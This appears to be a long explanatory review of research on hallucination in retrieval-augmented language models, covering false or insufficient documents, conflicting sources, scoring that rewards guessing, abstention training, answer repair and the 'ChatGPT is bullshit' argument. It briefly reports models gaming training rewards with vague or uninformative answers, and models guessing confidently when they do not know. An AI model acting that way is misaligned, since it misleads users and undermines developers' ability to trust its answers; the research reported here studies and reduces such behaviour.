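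The scores can also help detect errors. Given one hallucinated and one truthful response, a detector that combines these scores identified the hallucinated one about 75% of the time for this model, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. On a second dataset the figures were 79% and 71%. Sun and colleagues also built a repair that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the later feed-forward networks when the detector's score is too high. This reduced hallucinations somewhat, as judged by GPT-4o.

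The repair depends on the document being right. If a page wrongly dates *Brown* to 1955 and the model's memory has 1954, strengthening the copying heads would make the wrong answer more likely. The detector estimates where a token came from, not whether it is true.

### When the document is insufficient

A search can return a page on the right topic that does not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it alone. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what the error means is relevant but insufficient, while one that names CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient.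 The CERN story is a popular legend, but the passage is still sufficient because the definition does not require the text to be true.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition. Without being given the correct answers, the model produced labels that matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. They then ran several models on three sets of questions. In one set, whose questions require combining several facts, the documents were insufficient for 55% of questions.

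Models declined to answer less often when they had documents:

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is what retrieval is meant to produce. Gemini declined every question when it had no documents, so any correct answer it gave with them was a gain. But models also answered when the documents were insufficient. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones, according to Rashtchian and Juan. Questions with insufficient documents may be harder than average, which would exaggerate the increase but probably not account for all of it.

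Joren and colleagues suggest that any relevant text may raise a model's confidence. A similar effect could explain why news chatbots stopped declining questions as they gained web search.

Blocking every answer when the documents are insufficient would also remove many correct answers, because the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes the documents supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from its training. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the role had to come from the model's training. Other questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could easily be right.

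Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence. They fed both into a simple statistical model that predicted hallucinations, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. A developer can set a stricter threshold for medical questions than for trivia, but the system will then refuse more of them. For one model on the hardest set of questions, adding the sufficiency label was no better than using the confidence estimate alone.

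Another option is to search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a user asking for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents give only the server's ID, so an agent has to look up that ID in another database.

Retrieving more text at once is a cruder solution. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) point out in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that a longer input is more likely to contain the necessary information but also brings in irrelevant text, which makes answers worse. They split up the retrieved text instead of giving it to the model all at once.

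### When the document is wrong

A page can also contain a clear answer that is false. In 2024, for example, Google's search summaries included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved satirical or mistaken pages. Wu and colleagues studied this problem with 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each paired with a passage that contained the answer. They asked each model the question without the passage, to see how it answered from its training alone, and then with versions of the passage in which they had changed the answer.

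The changes ranged from subtle to absurd. They multiplied doses by between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or comical ones. The table shows how often a model's answer followed the passage when only its memory was right, and when only the passage was right:

| Model | Followed a false passage | Followed a correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
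| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct passages equally well, but GPT-4o followed false ones about twice as often. So a model can reject more false passages without also rejecting more correct ones. Every model followed correct passages more often than false ones, so none simply copied whatever it was given.

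The model's confidence and the plausibility of the passage help explain this. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the model's original answer. For every ten points of additional confidence, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models were also less likely to follow a passage the further its answer was from their original one.

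Subtle errors in a document can be more dangerous than large ones because a model may be less likely to reject them. In a question about olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, the correct maximum daily dose was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the passage gave 300 mg, ten times the correct dose, but switched to 45 mg when the passage gave that figure, which was 50% too high.

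An absurd passage occasionally helped. When GPT-4o was asked where a man named Ivan Rybovalov was born, it wrongly answered Kharkiv from memory. When it was given a passage with another wrong birthplace, Sevastopol, it repeated that. But when the passage had "Simpsonsopolis" instead, it gave the correct answer, Simferopol. The distorted name may have been similar enough to the real one to prompt the correct answer.

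A model will often answer more accurately by following a document over its memory. Suppose its memory is right 70% of the time, documents are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the document is right in 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of cases, and only memory is right in 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%. A model that always followed the document instead of its memory would gain about eight correct answers for each one it lost. If only 60% of documents were right, the figures would be 18% and 28%, and memory would be more accurate. Most of the passages in ClashEval were false, so its rates do not show how often false pages mislead models in ordinary use.

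The result also depends on the prompt. GPT-4 relied less on the passage when prompted to use its own judgment than when prompted to follow the passage strictly. A company that instructs its chatbot to follow its documents strictly may therefore make it more likely to repeat errors in them.

Adding more documents had mixed effects. When Wu and colleagues included four related documents alongside the false passage, GPT-4o followed the false passage 38% of the time instead of 58%. The drop for Claude Opus was smaller, from 29% to 24%, and the model also followed correct passages less often, 78% of the time instead of 90%.

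Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that chooses between the model's answers with and without the passage. It ranks the model's confidence in each answer against its usual confidence in that situation, then keeps the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where its memory or the passage was right, but it also rejected correct passages more often. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

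### When the documents disagree

On the open web, a search often returns several pages with different answers. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, collected questions for which this happens naturally. Six researchers worked over eight months to write questions with a single answer that search engines handle badly. Some searches return a mix of right and misleading answers, and others return nothing correct. The main results here are for a set of 254 questions, many of which require distinguishing between similar people or events, or counting items across pages:

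| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept revising questions until several models failed them, so the effect of search is more informative than the scores themselves. Search helped both GPT-5 models greatly, even though the results it returned were often misleading, but it halved the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model.

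The OpenAI models in the table used ChatGPT's built-in search, while Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into DeepSeek's prompt. When they did the same with GPT-4.1, its accuracy fell from 15.0% to 14.6%, although built-in search had raised it. A model that can write its own queries can look for better pages.

DeepSeek lost accuracy mostly on questions that it could have answered from memory. On facts that never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On questions about 2025, none of which it could answer without search, accuracy rose to 5.4%. The search results supplied a few new facts but led the model to abandon many correct answers it had in memory, as the false passages did in ClashEval.

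Models did slightly worse when the search results contained no correct answers than when they contained both correct and incorrect ones. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 30.0% of questions correctly in the first case and 34.7% in the second. The differences are small, and the questions with no correct results were also a little harder without search. Still, the differences suggest that a reader should worry at least as much when all the pages are wrong as when they openly disagree.

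Pham and colleagues also tested whether models could use the right page. Given only a helpful page, GPT-4.1 answered just 48% of the questions correctly, so better search would have fixed only part of the problem. Adding misleading or unhelpful pages lowered accuracy, especially for weaker models. When the helpful page came first, GPT-4o mini got 24.0% right with 12 such pages after it and 3.9% with 30. GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7% to 29.5% over the same range.

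People find these questions hard too. Five researchers who had not written the questions tried 50 of them, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They got 38.8% right on average, and the best got 64%. When they were given five pages, one of which had the answer, the average rose to 50.4%. On the same 50 questions, o3 got 28%. GPT-5's 63.8% on the full set suggests it does better than most of these people did, although Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and could not rule out that it had seen them.

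### A vetted library compared with Google

One way to avoid bad pages is to let experts choose the documents in advance. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested this with 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer. Their chatbots used the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review, or Google results, or no documents. The website covered half the questions. The other half came from common queries on a public question-and-answer site.

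The reviewers counted invented names, incorrect information and medical claims without evidence as hallucinations, so this was mainly a test of factuality:

| Documents | Model | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Center website | GPT-4 | 22 of 62 | 0 (0%) |
| Cancer Center website | GPT-3.5 | 30 of 62 | 2 (7%) |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 30 of 62 | 8 (27%) |
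| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 50 of 62 | 14 (28%) |
| None | GPT-4 | 62 of 62 | 23 (37%) |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 of 62 | 25 (40%) |

The rates in the table are based only on the questions each chatbot answered. Nishisako and colleagues divide by all questions, which gives 13% and 23% for the Google chatbots.

The benefit of Google depended on the topic. On questions that the Cancer Center covers, the two chatbots that used Google hallucinated in 5 of 42 answers (12%), compared with 27 of 62 (44%) without documents. On the other questions, they hallucinated in 17 of 38 answers (45%), compared with 21 of 62 (34%) without documents. The second difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Google made these answers more accurate. GPT-4 gave fewer false answers to these questions with Google only because it declined to answer about half of them.

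When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google chatbots named the turkey tail mushroom. Nishisako and colleagues classified this answer as a hallucination because the claim lacks adequate medical evidence. The chatbots may have copied it accurately from a page, but the researchers did not check the pages. The library chatbots answered none of the questions that the website didn't cover. This avoided false claims about mushrooms but left half of the questions unanswered. GPT-4 with the library also declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website did cover.

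The study has weaknesses. The models were old even when it appeared, one author did most of the grading, and two of its authors work at the institution that runs the website. But the same models performed very differently with different documents, and it is easy to check whether a hospital name was invented.

Faithfulness and source quality combine in a simple way. Let *f* be the share of claims that a system takes faithfully from its documents, *s* the share of those claims that are false in the documents, and *u* the share of its other claims that are false. Then

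share of false claims = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

Suppose that *f* is 95% and *u* is 50%. If a system uses a library in which 1% of the relevant claims are false, about 3.5% of its own claims will be false. If it uses web pages in which 15% are false, about 17% of its claims will be. Making both systems perfectly faithful would lower these rates to 1% and 15%, the same as the error rates of their sources. That would remove most of the errors from the system that uses the library, but few from the one that uses web pages.

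### How a model chooses between sources

A model cannot be faithful to two pages that contradict each other. In one of the earlier experiments that Pham and colleagues review, Wan and others found that models gave more weight to how closely a page matched the question than to signs of credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. This could be a problem for the question about mushrooms, because a shop's page titled "The best mushroom for fighting cancer" matches it closely, while a hospital's page on unproven treatments may not mention mushrooms in its title.

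Other experiments in the review found that models, like research agents, favor claims that appear often in the retrieved text. Repetition is good evidence if the pages are independent, but many websites copy from one another.

Models also tend to favor pages that agree with their parametric memory, particularly on common knowledge, and rely more on documents for obscure facts. This is reasonable when facts are stable, since their memory is most accurate for common facts, but it fails when a well-known fact changes, as when a new pope takes office. A coherent and convincing page can still override memory. This fits the olanzapine example, in which a plausible false dose did so but an absurd one did not.

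In experiments from 2022 that Pham and colleagues cite, contradictions between sources often had little effect on a model's confidence, whereas a human researcher might become less certain. A user of such a model would see a single confident answer, with no sign that the search had also found a page that disagreed.

Each of these cues has some use, and a model can also use dates, publishers and original documents when they appear in its input. GPT-5's large gain from search on SealQA suggests that newer models are much better at finding the right answer among misleading pages. The scores do not show whether GPT-5 judged the sources better, searched until it found a clearer page, or used its memory to reject the wrong answers.

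## Training models not to guess, and checking answers before they are shown

Even with good sources, a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and a model sometimes adds claims that its documents do not support. Developers can train a model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, or check its answer against documents and correct any errors. Both methods remove many errors but also some correct statements, and a check against documents cannot catch a mistake that also appears in the documents.

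### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading is one reason models still hallucinate after the training that follows pretraining. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a birthday right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and declining to answer earns none. They prove that declining is never the best response under such grading, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right.

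Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release, so a habit that raises scores is likely to end up in the product. Two OpenAI models had these results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

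Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers out of 10. The grading instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair answer that may contain hallucinations and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with invented facts.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, OpenAI pointed out that the proof covers any language model, including one with retrieval. Whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer, the grading still favors a guess. This will always happen with some questions, such as one about a birthday that nobody has published.

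### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take points off for wrong answers. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

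This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by guessing, so it should decline. Under ordinary grading the same guess scores +0.6. At 80% confidence the guess is worth making even with the penalty, since it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. (The preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but the formula and the journal version give 3.)

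Earlier researchers had used such penalties, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the question to include the scoring rule, because the right threshold depends on the stakes. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, but a wrong guess about an elevator's capacity could do a lot. If the question includes the rule, the same model can guess in one case and decline in the other. GPT-5-mini adjusted this way. When it was told that only correct answers would receive credit, it declined just 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. So its lower accuracy in the first test came from declining more questions, not from a lack of knowledge relative to o4-mini.

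Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then compares its two answers and declines if they conflict. The published scores imply these rates, in percent of all questions:

| Model | Correct | Correct with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
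| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. Under a penalty of one point per wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the safeguard.

The safeguard also helped at every penalty when the questions stated the scoring rule. But at a penalty of zero, the researchers replaced it with a version that picks the better of the two answers and never declines, so the small gains there are not evidence that caution improves scores on an ordinary test. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had declined every question, even though they declined more often as the penalty rose.

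This is good evidence that the scoring rule can decide whether a safeguard looks worth adopting. It is less certain that better scoring would lead to more honest models, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rule. Users also rarely state how confident they want a chatbot to be.

### How often models guess when they do not know

AA-Omniscience already penalizes wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer them without search. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is the rule above with *t* = 0.5.

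Leading models differ widely on the test's separate "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the version released in October 2026, lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting.

The gap was also wide earlier in the year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time (57%) but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 37% of all questions.

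A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because it can decline almost every question. On the earlier version of the test, Jackson and colleagues found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A high rate doesn't always mean many errors, either. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the current version, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, close to Astra's. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, its right answers easily outweigh its wrong ones. A user who would lose much more from a wrong answer than from no answer might still prefer a model that declines more often.

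The rate matters for search products because a model whose search finds nothing can answer only from memory. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, and the search finds the answer to 900, which the model copies correctly. It knows another 30 from memory, which leaves 70 it can't answer. If it guesses on 59% of those, it gives about 41 wrong answers, an error rate of 4.1%. If it guesses on 4%, it gives about three, an error rate of 0.3%, even though the search is no better.

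The real difference could be larger or smaller, because models may behave differently after a failed search than with no search. A failed search usually returns some documents, and Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when they had documents, even inadequate ones. A model that declines readily without search may therefore guess more with it.

Guessing can also lead a model to search for the wrong thing. In their launch article, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know of the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get irrelevant pages.

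### Training against retrieved documents

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used retrieval to grade models' answers and train them to guess less, a method they call binary retrieval-augmented reward. Retrieval happens only during training, so the trained model does not need to search when it answers users.

The researchers started with real requests from users of OpenAI's models and kept those whose answers contain checkable facts. For each request, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. During training, the model writes several answers to the same request, and software selects the eight passages most relevant to each answer. A larger language model, the verifier, then looks for contradictions between the answer and the passages. The answer receives a reward of 1 if the verifier finds none and 0 if it finds any, so a long biography with one wrong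 date gets no reward.

The training method scores each answer against its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of eight answers are free of contradictions, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Those two answers get about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make those two more probable. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

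"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also receives a reward of 1. This is much more cautious than the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. There, declining under a threshold of *t* is worth the same as receiving *t* points where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A full point for declining corresponds to a threshold of 100%, and the slightest doubt makes declining the better choice. On its own, this reward would favor a model that declines everything. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a second term, which penalizes the model for moving too far from its original probabilities:

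training objective = reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The easiest way to increase the objective is to leave confident correct answers alone and change the doubtful ones.

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of claims that lacked support in retrieved evidence for long answers, and the share of wrong answers for short ones. The larger version improved on all four tests:

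| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, unsupported claims | 76.2% | 45.8% |
| WildHallucination (long answers), unsupported claims | 47.6% | 29.2% |
| PopQA (short factual questions), wrong answers | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| GPQA (difficult multiple-choice questions), wrong answers | 50.0% | 28.3% |

In the last two results, the number of wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%. The paper's abstract describes these as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those figures are drops in percentage points.

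Much of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. After training, it declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA ones. The published figures imply that its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all questions on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. So for every 100 PopQA questions, the training removed 44 wrong answers and two right ones, which is a good trade for nearly any user. The loss was larger on GPQA, where the training removed 22 wrong answers and about five right ones. An ordinary leaderboard would rank the trained model lower on both tests.

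The training did not teach the model new facts. When Chen and colleagues required it to answer every PopQA question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before the training. Even when it could decline to answer, 60% of the PopQA answers it gave were wrong.

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims that were removed were unsupported. But when the penalty strength, β, was too low, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers.

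A more detailed reward had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with the percentage of supported claims as its reward, and it began to write vague, trivially true statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the quality of answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, it fell only to 53.9.

The average score on ten tests of other abilities, such as mathematics and coding, rose from 61.6 to 62.2. That result is partly by design, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any of these tests. Both models were also small and could answer few questions correctly, so they had many bad guesses to remove. A model that already answers most questions correctly has fewer bad guesses to remove and could lose more right answers.

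The verifier checks whether the passages contradict an answer, not whether they support it, so an invented detail that none of them mention still receives the full reward. But a true statement also keeps its reward when the search misses the page that supports it. Not checking for support seems to have done little harm here, because the long answers also improved when Chen and colleagues tested them for support.

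### Repairing finished answers

Besides training a model, a developer can correct its answers before users see them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared three ways of doing this. It used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported passages marked by hand. The answers include summaries, replies to questions and descriptions based on structured data.

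A detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. Human annotators found unsupported material in 740 of these, and in 203 answers that the detector missed. Software then split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. A language model acting as verifier estimated the probability that the document supported each claim, and the estimate was below 50% for 3,014 of them.

The simplest repair deletes all of those claims. A second replaces each claim with the closest passage from the document, or deletes it if no passage passes a further check. A third has another language model rewrite the claim. If the rewrite fails the check, this method tries replacement and then deletion. In one summary, a model wrote that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The document gave the possible prison term but not the date of the arrest. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting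 produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content:

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

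All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion removed the most errors but kept the least text, and rewriting did the reverse. Even the rewriting method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims, because so many rewrites and replacements failed the check.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Of the answers in which human annotators found no unsupported passages, the Qwen judge passed only 26% and the Gemma judge 2%. Because the judges flag so many answers that the annotators did not, the true share of faulty answers after repair is probably lower than the table shows.

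A shorter answer also gives a judge fewer chances to find a mistake, and Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can score arbitrarily well on such a measure by deleting more. They did not compare their method with deleting the same number of claims at random, so the effect of length alone is unknown. But the verifier was much better than chance at flagging unsupported claims. It flagged 37% of the claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations, including 86% of the unsupported ones.

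But it also flagged many good claims. Human annotators had marked only 40% of the 2,584 flagged claims in that group as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers the annotators considered clean, and deletion removed a quarter of their text on average. Some of these edits may have removed errors the annotators missed, but a system that cuts so much from sound answers would be hard to justify for everyday use.

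The amount of text kept is a poor measure of its quality. In a restaurant description, the replacement method swapped an unsupported claim about the ambiance for a sentence from the document calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". That sentence counts as kept text, although it doesn't describe the ambiance. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not ask people which version they found most useful, so a developer would still have to choose between a short answer and a fuller one with more errors.

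### When the documents are wrong

Both the training reward and the repair system use retrieved text as the standard of truth. The table shows how each would treat an answer about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, if it worked exactly as designed:

| Year in the document | Year in the answer | Training reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 (correct) | 1954 | 1 | Keeps it |
| 1954 (correct) | 1952 | 0 | Deletes or corrects it |
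| None | 1954 | 1 | Deletes it |
| None | 1952 | 1 | Deletes it |
| 1955 (wrong) | 1954 | 0 | Deletes it or changes it to 1955 |
| 1955 (wrong) | 1955 | 1 | Keeps it |

When the document is right, both methods do what a reader would want. When it has no date, a true answer and a false one earn the same reward, and the repair system deletes both. When the document is wrong, both methods favor the false answer, and the repair system can introduce an error into a correct answer. The reward depends only on agreement with the retrieved pages, whether or not such training could give a model truth as an aim.

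The quality of the documents therefore matters both when the model writes the answer and when the system checks it. A vetted library should seldom cause problems at either stage. On the open web, checking an answer against the same pages the model used to write it will miss any error the model copied from them.

The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested avoids this problem because it compares two of the model's own answers and needs no documents. But it misses any mistake that appears in both answers. With the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 still answered about 20% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly.

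Checking against separate sources would catch more false claims. Suppose a chatbot copies 1,000 claims faithfully from web pages, and 50 of them are false. A check against the same pages passes all 1,000. If the system instead checks them against other pages that are also wrong 5% of the time, but whose errors are independent of those in the first pages, it will flag nearly all of the 50 false claims and about 48 of the 950 true ones. Deleting every flagged claim would therefore remove about as many true claims as false ones. To avoid this, the system needs more evidence about which page is right, such as the text of the court's ruling.

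## The argument that a connected database does not make a model aim at truth

A system that checks its answers against documents will pass a false claim if the documents contain it. Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, raised a more basic objection in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argued that a database gives a language model more text to respond to but no concern for whether that text is true, so even its correct answers are bullshit in a technical sense. They claimed that connecting models to databases had failed, that nobody designed the models to represent the world, and that the models are indifferent to truth. The first claim was a fair reading of results from 2023 but is now out of date. The other two don't depend on error rates, so better retrieval alone cannot refute them.

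### Frankfurt's definition of bullshit

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" its technical sense in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Frankfurt therefore allowed that bullshit "need not be false" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). The bullshitter hides what he is up to. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells the residents of a town that its people make it wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether the town owes its charm to its natural resources instead, as long as the residents think he is sincere.

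Hicks, Humphries and Slater noticed that some of Frankfurt's own examples involve no such deception. When Fania Pascal was ill, she told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She was not trying to deceive him about how much she knew of how such a dog feels. They therefore distinguished hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which is said with indifference to truth but without that intention.

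Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths. Any intentions it does have reflect its design, and its designers wanted text that people could not tell from human writing. True sentences are often likely ones, so ChatGPT may be right more often than chance, but so may a human bullshitter. They applied the term to correct answers as well as wrong ones because the same process produces both. For the same reason, they rejected the word "hallucination", which suggests that something unusual happens when an answer is false.

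They were more tentative about hard bullshit. Developers select models for sounding like people, and if such selection can give a program goals, one goal may be to pass for an ordinary conversation partner. That claim depends on disputed views about the mind, but the argument about databases needs only soft bullshit.

### From a database query to a convincing answer

The argument covers two ways of connecting a model to a database. In the first, developers train the model on the database's contents. This changes the probabilities of the words the model generates, so its output becomes more like the text in the database. The model will repeat the information there more often, but not necessarily correctly. Training on court records, for example, might make "1954" more likely in a sentence about *Brown v. Board of Education*, but the model could still give the wrong year in a similar sentence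 about another case.

In the second, the model consults the database while answering, as in retrieval-augmented generation. It turns the user's question into a query, receives the result as further input, and builds a response from it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater compared this to the way a model responds to a person, with the database as another source of text. They also pointed out that the model writes the query the same way it writes everything else, by estimating what text is likely to come next. No separate part of the system determines what information is needed. The model may send the database the wrong query or misinterpret the result.

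This describes the mechanics accurately, including those of later search agents. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater also concluded that the model uses the database to make its answers more convincing and does not try to pass on what the database contains. That doesn't follow from the mechanics alone. A court clerk's vocal cords work the same way whether she is reading a record aloud or making it up, so we couldn't tell from a description of them which she was doing.

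One could test this with cases where the likeliest-sounding answer differs from the one in the document. Wu and colleagues did something close to this and found that models usually followed a correct passage over a wrong answer from memory. That looks more like passing on information than saying whatever sounds best. But a critic could reply that a passage in the input changes what sounds best, and that copying from a source is a good way to be convincing. The behavior fits both descriptions, so the argument has to rest on claims about design or indifference.

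### What the argument takes from Shah and Bender

Hicks, Humphries and Slater supported their conclusion with a passage from *Situating Search* (2022), by Chirag Shah and Emily Bender. Shah and Bender were responding to proposals from Google for search systems that would answer questions in conversation instead of listing pages. One proposal listed reasoning about arithmetic, geography and time among the problems researchers still had to solve. Shah and Bender called this a "category error". They argued that language models learn to predict words, and that a model that gets a sum right has merely happened to combine suitable strings from its training data.

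The passage is about language models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about models that read retrieved pages. The part about arithmetic is also out of date, because models that began by learning to predict words now solve very difficult mathematical problems. We therefore can't infer the limits of a model's abilities from a description of its training task, although solving these problems doesn't mean that a model aims at truth.

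The two papers are also in tension over whether a model's output has meaning. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on forms cannot learn the meanings. Shah and Bender relied on this argument and added in a footnote that models are not even making things up, because any meaning in the output comes from the reader. Taken strictly, this would rule out the charge of bullshit, because a string without meaning is neither true nor false, and the model would have no truth to be indifferent to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater avoided this problem by accepting that a model's sentences are usually meaningful, or at least that we can talk about them as if they were, but this meant keeping the conclusion about form without the premise that supported it.

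### Whether connecting a database has failed

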